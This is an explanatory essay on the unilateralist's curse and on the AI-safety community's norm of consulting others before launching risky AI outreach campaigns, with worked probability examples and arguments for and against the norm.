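# Consulting others before launching risky AI outreach projects: the unilateralist's curse in practice

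## The argument that well-meaning people acting alone start too many harmful projects

The consultation norm, common among people who work on AI safety, is that anyone planning a public project on AI risk that could backfire should first ask others who know the field, give weight to their answers, and change or drop the project if enough of them expect harm. Most of these projects are AI outreach: press work, videos, advertising, campaigns and courses that aim to inform or persuade people outside the field.

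Support for the norm is strongest around effective altruism (EA). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) defines EA in its *CEA press kit* as both a research field and a practical movement whose members use evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded CEA at Oxford in 2011, and it runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups. Its community health team, which also handles conflicts and misconduct, is the best-known place to take a risky plan for advice.

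The reasoning behind the norm comes from a philosophy paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), whose examples are not about AI. In one, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery would help people develop defences, but it would also help anyone trying to build a weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, after which it can't be made secret again.

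When several well-meaning people can each start a project alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides, so harmful projects start too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if nobody is selfish and the person who acts is no more foolish than the others, because one optimistic judgment is enough to start the project when four or nine others are cautious. The clearest historical case they give is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

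Economists already knew this pattern from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. In the early 1970s three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, noticed that companies which won auctions for US oil leases were earning unexpectedly low returns. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) explains that the highest bid came from the company with the most optimistic estimate of the oil, while the true amount was probably closer to the average estimate. This happens only when the prize is worth roughly the same to everyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background to that year's economics prize, contrasts such cases with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where each bidder's valuation is a matter of taste and the others' bids carry no information about it. A project for the common good is like the oil lease in this respect, but an overconfident oil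 company loses its own money, whereas a bad public project harms everyone who shares the cause.

### The model, worked for an advertising campaign

Suppose N groups could each pay for the same national advertising campaign about AI risk. Let V* be the campaign's true value, where zero means no net good or harm. Each group's estimate of the campaign's value is V* plus a random error, and the group runs the campaign if its estimate is above zero.

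Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so that F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. When the campaign is harmful, V* is negative, and a person rightly holds back as long as their error is no larger than −V*. The chance of that is F(−V*). If the errors are independent, the chance that all N people hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one of them launches the campaign is

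1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose V* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that a typical mistake is about as large as the harm. One person acting alone goes ahead wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 29% with two people, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% at four people, but it is 49.9%.) The chance approaches 100% as more people are added, unless errors have a maximum size and the campaign's harm exceeds it.

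The severity of a campaign's harm matters as much as the number of people who could launch it. With five people, a milder campaign (V* = −0.5) goes ahead 84% of the time, while a much worse one (V* = −2) goes ahead only 11% of the time. The expected loss, which is each value multiplied by the probability that the campaign goes ahead, peaks near V* = −1. The curse therefore does most of its damage through moderately harmful projects, which are bad enough to matter but close enough to neutral that a sensible person could misjudge them.

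Errors of judgment rarely stop a good project. If the campaign is worth +1, the chance that at least one of the five launches it is above 99.9%, because all five would have to be too pessimistic for it not to happen. A harmful campaign goes ahead if just one of them is too optimistic about its value.

The curse is a bias in the group's decision that comes from letting the highest estimate decide. It does not require overconfident planners, since the errors in the model are symmetric and the average of the five estimates is correct. Excessive optimism would be a further problem, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in an earlier working-paper version, distinguish from the curse because an optimist can make a mistake even when there are no other planners. Good individual judgment gives less protection than one might expect. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay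 on advocacy for AI systems that may merit moral concern, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a hard case correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is about 35%.

These figures rest on a number of assumptions:

- Everyone has the same aim. They disagree about whether the campaign would serve it, and about nothing deeper.
- Their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely.
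- The campaign's value does not depend on who runs it.
- Each person can act without the others' help or permission, and decides on their own estimate alone.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues call the last of those conditions, the power to act whatever the others think, a unilateralist situation. They propose a principle of conformity for people in this situation, under which each person acts alone less often, by just enough that the group would start neither too many projects nor too few if everyone did the same. The principle applies equally where any one person can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues concede that there have been many mavericks whom one would not have wanted to hold back, but they describe three ways of following the principle.

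The most obvious remedy is to share information and reasoning before anyone decides. In the model, if the five people pool their estimates and act on the average, their independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to about 0.45, and the harmful campaign goes ahead only about 1% of the time. In practice, though, people may not know who else is considering the same project. Talking also takes time, and when the information itself is dangerous, sharing it may be the act in dispute. And people often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

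A person who cannot talk to the others can still discount their own estimate. Careful bidders do this in auctions by shading their bids: they bid what the lease would be worth on the supposition that theirs turns out to be the highest estimate in the room. The counterpart for the campaign is to ask what it is worth supposing that everyone else has looked at it and decided against. Formally, one works out

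P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

where "win" means being the person whose decision settles the matter, and acts only if the expected value of V* on that supposition is positive.

Bostrom and colleagues solve this for a case in which the true values of possible projects also follow a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two such people the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1. Someone acting alone whose estimate is exactly 1 can expect a true value of about 0.5, since roughly half of a promising estimate is luck. If four people can act, the same person's expected gain falls to zero, because their decision makes a difference only when the other three have all made lower estimates and held back.

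If four people all apply the threshold of 1, without communicating, the harmful campaign goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, while a campaign worth +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time. But each person has to know roughly how many others there are, how reliable everyone's estimates are, and that the others are using the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do the calculation, and *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) found across eight experiments that people usually discount too little. Aaron Scher's *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, written with AI safety in mind, suggests a rougher version, which is to treat inaction as evidence against doing something when many people could have done it and none has.

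The remaining approach changes what people do without changing what they believe. Someone may still think the campaign is a good idea but leave the decision to the group, or to one person in it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought." Their deliberately silly example is a rule that the tallest person able to act decides for all. Even that would help, because it reduces the number of people whose errors can start the campaign from five to one. More serious versions are to defer to existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, where no vote is possible, to act only if one believes the majority would vote in favour. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines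 in February 1975.

The table gives the model's results for five people under different ways of deciding.

| How five people decide | Campaign worth −1 goes ahead | Campaign worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Every method that stops bad campaigns also stops a few good ones, and a badly chosen method stops many. Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer (2018), in a talk at an EA conference in London, prefer a majority vote to unanimity because unanimity is too strict. The model supports their view, since all five people would favour the campaign worth +1 only 42% of the time.

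### Where asking others first fits in

The consultation norm is mainly a way to share information and reasoning. The planner describes the campaign, hears objections, and may learn about a risk that someone else saw first. Dalton and Vollmer also treat this sharing as the remedy, so a researcher who learns that four colleagues think a release unwise should lower their own estimate of its value. But the norm also includes some deference. A planner who has listened to every objection and remains unpersuaded should still hold back if the objections are serious and numerous enough.

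In the 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues leave the question of whom to consult for further discussion. Their model counts only the estimates of people who could launch the campaign themselves. They see a case for including everyone competent to judge, or everyone the project would affect. They also note that counting only those able to act may bias the result, because people who thought the idea was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. (In advertising, the organisations with a campaign budget might largely be the ones that already believe in campaigns.) However, they see reasons to exclude anyone who intends to go ahead regardless of the vote. In the working paper, they add that outsiders may lack the information they need to judge, and that it may be unsafe to give it to them.

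The paper also leaves open how much weight the answers should carry. Its thresholds and votes apply to a known number of equally reliable people, so they do not readily translate into advice for someone who has drafted a campaign and received three discouraging emails.

Advocates of the norm have had to supply their own rule, and the most definite one comes from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, the organisation tells planners to consult informed people in the field, try to reach a common view of the project's value, and stop if a significant minority still expects significant harm. An adviser who merely finds the project unimpressive does not count as an objector. Letting a minority stop a project is still stricter than the majority vote in the 2016 paper. If two objectors out of five were enough,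 and each objected whenever their own estimate fell below zero, the campaign worth +1 would go ahead 82% of the time rather than 97%. The actual rule is looser than this example because objectors must expect significant harm, but how much looser depends on what they consider significant.

CEA's community health team advises planners without setting such a threshold. In a 2023 post announcing its change of name to Community Health & Special Projects, the team says it helps decision-makers weigh the risks and benefits of projects with significant downside risk (the chance of leaving things worse than if nobody had tried). It asks people with plans to "loop us in, but don't assume it's totally covered or uncovered." On its current page, *Community health*, it adds that some risks are worth taking. This advice leaves the decision with the planner, whereas under the 80,000 Hours rule a planner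 who still believes in the campaign may have to give it up.

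## The case for asking others before starting an AI outreach project

The unilateralist's curse applies to projects that many people could start and that would hurt all of them if they went badly. Advocates of the consultation norm think AI outreach fits this description unusually well. Writers at 80,000 Hours give the fullest account of why. They worry most about what they call fragile fields, where one person's mistake can set everyone back. A fragile field is usually young, with no established reputation to absorb a blunder and no reliable feedback on whether people are succeeding. Experts don't agree on the problem, so outsiders judge it by the people working on it. Opponents may use one group's mistake against all the others, and some of the information people handle may be dangerous to spread. A field that is going unexpectedly well is also fragile, since a random shock is more likely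 to make it worse than better.

Global health has few of these features. The field is enormous, most people accept it as legitimate, and its results are often measurable. By contrast, 80,000 Hours thinks AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest" work it recommends. People still dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work consists of coordinating groups whose interests conflict. This ranking is a judgment, and it covers policy and strategy rather than outreach. But outreach has the same features, and it also addresses an audience. By the same reasoning, the danger should shrink as the field grows, and 80,000 Hours accepts that several of its worries matter much less in large, settled fields.

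### How a campaign can hurt people who had no part in it

A public campaign that goes wrong can change how people see everyone who works on the same problem, whereas an unpublished novel wastes only its author's time. The largest example 80,000 Hours gives is the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had said he was making money to give it away. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, and the scandal damaged the standing of every cause he had claimed to support. FTX was not an outreach project, so its collapse is evidence of how far blame can spread but little evidence of how often campaigns fail.

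Most reputational damage is smaller. A fundraiser who approaches wealthy donors before thinking through the obvious objections comes across as naive, and those donors become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. Mediocre work can also hurt a field's reputation, because people tend to judge a field by its typical example. 80,000 Hours compares this to an academic CV with five papers in top journals, which can look less impressive if it also lists ten papers that nobody would publish.

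First impressions of an organisation can be hard to change, as 80,000 Hours found from its own publicity. In its early years it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, to donate much of the income. Its staff thought this was a good option but weren't confident it was the best. They took the easy publicity anyway, and both the organisation and EA as a whole became heavily associated with the idea. Many people still think it is the organisation's top recommendation, although 80,000 Hours has said several times that most people should not do it. First impressions last because most readers give a new organisation only a moment's attention, later journalists draw on earlier coverage, and the first message attracts supporters who then entrench it.

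It is a good example because the publicity worked. The people behind it believed their message, yet they spent years trying to correct the result. The example doesn't show that asking others first would have prevented the problem.

Dalton and Vollmer make a similar point about AI. If someone is among the first to talk publicly about developing AI safely, their reputation may become linked to the idea and other people may copy how they discuss it. Dalton and Vollmer present this as a possible benefit, since a careful early speaker can improve the whole debate if the next person would have done worse, but a careless one can harm it in the same way. They also warn that messages get simpler as they spread. Earning to give went from one option among several to something everyone should do, and then to something no one should do. Planners should therefore consider what crude version of their message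 people will remember.

*Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work*, written for fellows of a Cambridge programme on existential risk, lists further ways large-scale communications can go wrong. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.) A campaign might turn a policy into a partisan issue, popularise a misleading description of the problem that is hard to dislodge, or draw in people with worse intentions. The author still thinks some of this work should happen now and more later, and wrote the list partly to help people fix problems in good projects.

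Newcomers can easily miss two other harms. The first is spreading sensitive information. Someone who learns that a new technology could serve as a weapon may want to alert the public to put pressure on politicians, but 80,000 Hours points out that this can also alert people who would use the weapon. The second is crowding out other projects. A group that announces a series of AI safety videos may discourage a better-qualified group from making one, and if the first group then loses interest, nobody makes the videos. 80,000 Hours believes it delayed similar projects within EA just by saying that it would research careers.

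A correct message can still fail if it is delivered badly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply, but after a series of miscommunications and hospital quarrels, his colleagues came to see him as a crank and abandoned the practice. Thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right.

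The argument for consultation is that planners often can't see these harms well themselves. The harms fall mostly on other people, and a newcomer can't tell which facts are sensitive, who else has a similar plan, or whether someone has already tried the idea and dropped it. If an obvious approach in a fragile field appears to be unused, 80,000 Hours advises finding out why before trying it. The planner's limited view would be a reason to ask even if only one group could run the campaign, so this argument doesn't depend on the unilateralist's curse.

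### What CEA's community health team offers

In *What does "community health" mean?*, CEA's community health team says, "We care about the net effect, not minimizing risk." Its advice on one sensitive area, teaching high-school students about EA and related ideas, is consistent with that. CEA (2021) asked anyone planning such a programme to get in touch, and offered advice and introductions to other organisers. It thought the risks were worth tracking and reducing, but did not normally justify significantly changing, delaying or shrinking a project.

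In CEA's *Community Health & Special Projects*, the staff explained that they changed the team's name in 2023 because people mostly thought of them as working on mental health and personal conflicts. They hoped a broader name would encourage people to bring them other concerns. CEA has since gone back to the shorter name. In late November 2026, its staff page, *Meet the team*, listed five people under "Community Health", led by Julia Wise, a former social worker.

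The staff's examples of risky projects have varied slightly over the years. The 2023 post and the answers to common questions mention policy work and work involving minors. A version of the team's page under the longer name, *Community health and special projects*, lists political work and programmes for high-school students, while CEA's page under the shorter name lists only the high-school programmes. The closest match to AI outreach is on an older staff page, where CEA credits Catherine Low, one of its community liaisons, with particular experience of projects that concern policy, enter a new field or place, touch a sensitive topic or "involve significant outreach." A national advertising campaign about AI risk would meet several of those conditions. But none of these pages mentions AI outreach by name, and the team's list of its own articles, *Our writing & resources*, includes advice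 on political campaigns and camps for teenagers but nothing on AI outreach.

In 2023 the team was also considering whether to move more of its resources into AI safety. That work might have included investigating concerns about individuals, supporting people's well-being and helping organisations plan together for what the team called "crunch time". In a reply under the post, a team member wrote that AI safety had many new organisations and little institutional memory, and so more opportunity to repeat old mistakes, and that large amounts of money and power were moving around the field. The same person regretted the word "pivot", which might suggest a bigger change than they expected. CEA's 2026 staff page still lists the liaisons as contacts for problems in the EA community. The team has experience of AI safety through one of them, Jonathan Mannhart, who previously built the community health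 framework for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps.

The team can't approve or forbid a campaign. In a post on how it handles harm between members, CEA (2022) told people running local groups that "CEA doesn't dictate your choices as an organizer." The team can keep people out of CEA's own events and has at times warned other organisations about someone, but these are mainly responses to personal misconduct. The team member conceded in 2023 that it has fewer such options in AI safety.

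The team may still have influence through funding. In one of 19 cases it handled over about a year, around 2021, it advised a funder about a grant that might have posed a reputational risk. Low also advises EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that is now part of CEA and includes one for work on transformative AI. A planner who hopes for a grant may find the team's advice hard to ignore, which is one reason critics object to its conflicts of interest. Low has acknowledged a similar difficulty in a case about a person rather than a project. The team passed on information about an applicant to the organisers of a 2024 summer camp in Germany and told them the decision was theirs, but she accepts that they may have felt pressured. The team has since stopped sharing private information outside CEA.

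Help with the media has changed more. In an older guide, CEA offered to look up a reporter's past work, find out who else the reporter had approached, and hold practice interviews. The guide advised people never to give an interview on the spot, to assume that anything they said might appear in print, and to settle beforehand on one to three points. Practice interviews mattered because the natural answer is often the wrong one. If a reporter asks whether butter is blue, a trained speaker says that it is white or yellow, because denying that it is blue gives the reporter a much stranger quotation. But this service was for people facing questions about EA, and the staff said they were not professional media advisers.

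The team later handed communications work to a specialist, as it explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and CEA now has a separate marketing and communications team that deals with journalists. In its review of 2025, CEA (2026) reports that this team ended the year with three people instead of the planned seven and gave other organisations only occasional help. For example, it advised the Shrimp Welfare Project on an appearance on *The Daily Show*. Someone planning AI advertisements or videos might get useful advice from CEA, but shouldn't count on a full professional review.

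### How people in AI safety have used the norm

In 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, applied the unilateralist's curse to mass outreach about AI. Replying to a call for urgent public campaigning, the commenter feared that many people posting without a shared plan or any knowledge of what persuades would lead the public to associate AI safety with uninformed, overconfident pessimists. The commenter also warned that civil disobedience could leave campaigners feared and shut out of later discussions. The commenter advised testing a message on friends or a small paid online sample before using it on a large audience, and choosing letters to elected representatives over mass posting when unsure what works. The commenter still thought that doing most of what the call proposed was probably better than doing nothing. A small test can show whether a message persuades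 or confuses people, but not how journalists or political opponents will react to a national campaign.

Nonlinear, an organisation that set out to fund and incubate AI safety projects, gives an example of someone stopping. One of its staff asked a number of experts about a possible project. Many liked it, but some had various concerns. The staff member found these unconvincing but dropped the project anyway, because the critics had more experience in the area. This is an example of what the 2016 paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought", and it goes further than a majority vote would. However, it is a single case, and the staff member who described it did not say what the project was. Nobody can know whether dropping it prevented harm or lost something valuable.

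The website AISafety.info, which answers common questions about AI risk, is less cautious. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* accepts that poor outreach can do more harm than good and that some people shouldn't attempt it, but also suggests that the field may have been too cautious. Now that the public has heard of AI risk, a new video is unlikely to give anyone their first impression of it, though it can still change an existing impression for better or worse. The argument that first impressions last is therefore weaker for audiences that already know the subject, and stronger where there is less material. The site suggests that outreach in languages such as Chinese or Russian could have a significant impact.

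AISafety.info recommends different standards for different formats. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, releases one only if it will be the best available on its topic, at least for a particular audience. A podcast only needs to be quite good, and a talk can be less polished than that. Newcomers should start with low-profile work, ask people they trust how to improve it, and move to larger audiences only if it seems to be going well. This way, they consult others throughout a project and have some results to show advisers before the risks become large.

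### From draft campaign to decision

The amount of consultation should depend on the size of the project. 80,000 Hours thinks a few university events need little vetting, while advocacy for a major change in government policy needs a lot. A national advertising campaign is closer to the policy advocacy.

The campaign's planners would do best to ask people likely to notice different mistakes: a researcher who can check the claims, someone who has run public campaigns, someone who deals with the officials the advertisements might annoy, and anyone already doing similar work. Some of these people should have no stake in the idea. CEA's community health team is also worth asking if the campaign involves policy or teenagers. AISafety.com's directory, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, lists advisers who offer free calls, though their purpose is to help people contribute, not to vet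 campaigns. In deciding whom to trust, 80,000 Hours gives more weight to a record of good judgment on similar questions than to formal expertise, and very little to a random uninformed person's disagreement.

Dalton and Vollmer suggest sending a one-page summary, which makes it easy for busy people to reply. For an advertising campaign, the summary should cover the audience, the budget and anything that would be hard to reverse. The planners should attach the draft advertisements, because advisers can't judge tone from a summary. If the material is sensitive, they should start with one or two trusted people. They should ask each adviser separately whether the campaign would do harm, how serious the harm would be and why. Advisers who have already heard each other's views may share the same mistake, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

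When the people consulted disagree, the planners should check where each objection came from. If three people repeat a worry they heard from the same colleague, that counts as one objection. If the planners can fix a problem, for example by rewriting a misleading advertisement, they should do so and ask again. Vollmer admits that he has asked for a lot of feedback and then carried on with his original plan. Dalton recommends taking a week or two to absorb criticism before moving on.

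If two of five advisers still expect serious harm, that is probably enough to stop the campaign under the 80,000 Hours rule. But if good and bad campaigns are equally common, and each adviser is independently right 84% of the time, a three-to-two vote in favour means the campaign is about five times as likely to be good as bad. Stopping it then makes sense only if the harm from a bad campaign would be more than about five times the benefit from a good one. That is plausible for a national campaign that could leave the public with a misleading idea for years, but much less plausible for a talk to a student society.

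## The case that the norm works as gatekeeping and discourages initiative

Critics of the consultation norm mostly accept the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse. But they think that people in AI safety already hold back too much, and that a duty to ask gives power to whoever can refuse.

### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if one "backtests" their principle of conformity on history, it is not clear that following it would have done any good, because many advances began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and so revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

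*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, builds its case on this concession. It adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning in 1983 to be a false alarm. It also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments, volunteers gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. Loyalty to friends also encourages conformity, and institutions punish dissent with penalties ranging from a missed promotion to prison. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, so it asks advocates of caution to name the specific harm they fear.

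In the model, extra caution could block many good campaigns. Four people who act only on an estimate above 1 have already corrected for the curse, whether they calculated that threshold or reached it out of fear of what colleagues would think. Suppose they reached it out of fear, then read about the curse and raise the threshold to 2. The chance that a campaign worth −1 goes ahead falls from 9% to less than 1%, but the chance that a campaign worth +1 goes ahead also falls, from 94% to 50%.

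Bostrom and colleagues have several answers. Successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. The imagined vote could also include more people, and many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg to leak. Finally, even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, that may be because past societies were much too deferential, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction. It may not do so where people already prize originality, as they do in modern science. This last answer is a large concession, because it makes the case for the norm depend on whether people who do AI outreach now lean towards acting or holding back, which can't be determined from a list of heroes.

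A commenter under the LessWrong post points out that some of the heroes don't fit the model, which assumes that everyone has the same aim. The Church did not share Galileo's aim (he appeared in the 2013 version of the paper), and many of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers were involved in what the documents revealed. The commenter thinks the curse describes EA better, because most of its members joined with similar ideas of the common good.

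The post also cites Ignaz Semmelweis in support of its argument, while 80,000 Hours uses him as a warning. Both uses are reasonable. His colleagues came to reject handwashing, so deferring to them would have led to more deaths, but advice on how to present his findings might have prevented some. His case supports having planners consult others without making them obey the majority.

### When one objection is enough to stop a project

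An adviser who can stop a project has the same kind of power as a planner who can start one, but in the opposite direction. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If all five cared only about the common good, the one most pessimistic about a resolution would determine the outcome.

MacAskill (2022), in *EA and the current funding situation*, calls this the "bureaucrat's curse" and reports having seen something close to it in EA. When a planner asks for feedback and one person objects strongly, it feels irresponsible to go ahead, even in cases where the planner should. At worst, he has seen people cite unilateralism as a reason why EA organisations shouldn't compete with one another. (Linchuan Zhang pointed out in a comment that the bureaucrat's curse is a special case of the unilateralist's curse.)

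In the model, all five people favour the campaign worth +1 only 42% of the time (0.841 to the power of five). A planner who asks five such advisers and stops at the first objection therefore abandons a good campaign 58% of the time, compared with 3% under a majority vote. With ten advisers, a planner following the same rule abandons it 82% of the time. Good campaigns of lower value are stopped more often, and five advisers with a veto would block one worth +0.5 about 84% of the time.

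If any of the five advisers can veto a campaign, the one worth −1 gets through about 0.01% of the time, compared with 3% under majority rule. But if good and bad campaigns are equally common, a veto is better than majority rule only when a bad campaign does at least 18 times as much harm as a good one does good.

Defenders can reply that the norm is to seek advice and has never required unanimity. MacAskill himself recommends following the median view. The 80,000 Hours rule applies only when a significant minority objects. Scher, who defends the norm, considers a fund in which any one of ten managers can block a grant, and proposes majority rule instead.

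This is a good defense of the norm as its advocates write it down, but people may follow a stricter version. The Nonlinear staff member, for example, gave way to objections that seemed unconvincing. A planner who asks people one at a time and gives up at the first firm no is giving each adviser a veto that none of them asked for. Sometimes one objection should be enough, for instance when an adviser knows that the advertisements would expose a confidential negotiation. The planner can then stop because that fact is decisive, without deferring to anyone.

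MacAskill's wider judgment looks poor in hindsight. He wrote in May 2022 that people in EA were generally too cautious and were managing the risks of harm "pretty well", and he treated Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune as evidence in favor of ambition. FTX collapsed six months later, but the calculation about vetoes doesn't depend on his wider judgment.

### Who has to ask, and who hears the answer

One objection to the norm is that only small projects seem to have to follow it. Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, complains that if he wants to do something "cool and risky" on his own, he has to beware of the unilateralist's curse and build consensus. Meanwhile Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which gives away Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, gave $30 million to OpenAI. It also supported economic policy advocacy that Sempere thinks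 contributed to the American inflation of 2021. He estimates that the foundation directed about 90% of EA funding, and he sees no reliable way for ordinary members to alert it to its mistakes. He thinks the leadership wants to reduce the variance from people it doesn't deeply trust, and that it is slow to trust people.

Eric Neyman, replying to Sempere's forum post, thinks the charge of hypocrisy misunderstands the curse. He imagines a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear. If 1,000 thoughtful people each have such a button and nobody has pressed it, their restraint is evidence that pressing it would be a mistake. Someone with the only button has no such evidence and can just ask whether the world would be better without mosquitoes. When Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, Moskovitz was close to that position, because he was one of very few billionaires, perhaps the only one,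 giving on EA principles. Someone who wants to start an AI advocacy group with inflammatory tactics is like one of the 1,000, because many people could have started one and none had.

Neyman is right about the curse, but the curse is only one reason to consult. A sole funder can still make mistakes that harm other people. In the model, pooling estimates reduces a sole planner's errors just as it reduces a group's, so a foundation with a unique opportunity would gain as much from good advice as anyone else. Sempere does not show that Open Philanthropy failed to seek such advice. His complaint is better supported as one about accountability. Even JWS, a critical commenter who rejected the idea that leaders use talk of risk to keep ordinary members in line, thought the phrase "leadership without consent" described something real.

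The complaint about conflicts of interest is about how information might be used after a planner asks for advice. A commenter on CEA's 2023 post about the community health team noted that some of the team's staff also advised EA Funds, and asked whether anyone would review such overlaps. When someone asked why this was a noteworthy conflict, the commenter answered that the team mostly hears bad news about people, some of it false or exaggerated. Suppose someone socially awkward makes another person uncomfortable at an event without realising it. If the team hears about it and tells grantmakers, the awkward person may lose a grant for reasons unrelated to the project. The commenter proposed that the staff give up the advisory role.

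The overlap has an obvious justification, since a funder that never hears about serious misconduct may fund more of it. The team was considering leaving CEA, which it thought might give it useful independence but make coordination harder. It is still part of CEA. It later decided to keep private information inside CEA, but that doesn't seem to address the complaint, because EA Funds is now inside CEA too. Nobody in the exchange named a project that had lost a grant this way, but someone with a half-formed idea might still reasonably hesitate to describe it to a person who may later advise on their application.

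Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, faced more direct pressure when they wrote a paper criticising their own field's methods, published in late 2021. By Cremer's account, they consulted far more widely than the norm requires, producing 28 versions and seeking comments from more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. She said that some reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments, but others tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars also warned the pair that they could lose their EA funding if they criticised central figures. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether that fear was justified, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the work.

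MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry, that he wanted to fund in-depth criticism of EA, and that anyone who needed money for such work should write to him. The paper did come out, and the account gives only one side. The case also concerns an academic critique, where the feared harm was more to the authors' careers and institutions than to the public. But it shows a weakness in consultation that would apply equally to an outreach campaign. Twenty reviewers who all depend on one funder may share a single worry, so their objections count for much less than twenty independent ones.

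MacAskill accepted a version of this a few months later, when he wrote that excessive deference might damage EA's thinking even more than money did. His main example of a remedy was an FTX Future Fund programme that let many people make grants, which ended when FTX collapsed. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, former CEA employee hbesceli (2026) thinks that deferring to leaders and experts is often sensible, since nobody can work everything out alone, but that this is why they must deserve the trust.

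### Newcomers who hold back

80,000 Hours expects that the cautious readers who least need the warnings in its article will be the most likely to take them to heart. It says that one of its biggest concerns about the article is discouraging people from starting valuable projects. This fits MacAskill's impression that the harmful projects he had heard about came from people who wanted power or didn't care what others thought, while people who worried about acting alone got feedback and changed course. If 80,000 Hours and MacAskill are both right, the norm mostly restrains people who would have been careful anyway.

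How much this discouragement matters depends on whether anyone else would do the work. Suppose it leads two of five possible planners to drop out. In the model, the chance that someone launches the campaign worth −1 falls from 58% to 40%, while the campaign worth +1 still goes ahead more than 99% of the time, so losing the two planners seems to do more good than harm. But if only one person would ever have run the good campaign, and that person drops out, its chance falls from 84% to zero. And if the careful planners would have run the campaign better, a possibility the model leaves out, discouraging them leaves it to the careless ones.

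Evidence that newcomers are scared off is mostly anecdotal. In one online discussion, a person new to AI safety research was unsure whether to publish an idea that might do harm if someone built on it, and decided to show it to someone more experienced first. A commenter replied that many newcomers are paralysed by the fear of causing accidental harm, and that telling them to get approval makes the anxiety worse. The commenter would publish less if a leading researcher had to review every post. The commenter also argued that the newcomer needed a reason to expect the consequences to be large, not just irreversible, since almost any internet comment is irreversible. That seems right for a first research project, though it is easier to find such a reason for a national campaign.

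Planners who ask publicly about risks may make their own projects look worse. A commenter under *Managing risks while trying to do good* had done this and mostly regretted it. Because few people ask, readers conclude that the project is unusually risky rather than unusually well checked, while a rival whose founders kept quiet escapes suspicion. Asking friends in private avoids the problem, but newcomers may have few friends in the field, and those friends may all think alike. The commenter suggested a separate forum that only people willing to help with such checks would see. The post itself argues that altruists have an incentive to play down risks because they want to be seen doing good. If the commenter's experience is typical, public consultation strengthens that incentive.

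People who run AI outreach now complain more broadly that worry about respectability has kept the field from speaking plainly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, defends a plan he devised for the campaign group ControlAI, whose staff brief politicians directly about the risk of human extinction from AI. He thinks most politicians and members of the public have never heard the argument, but that policy organisations act as if the problem were persuasion and so worry about the "Overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people can discuss. Alfour calls this "self-defeatingly overthinking it". In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes "a serious courage problem" in EA and says she sees fear in people's eyes when they consider opposing AI companies. She also writes that a mistake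 of her own scared her because it showed that she too could stumble and cause harm.

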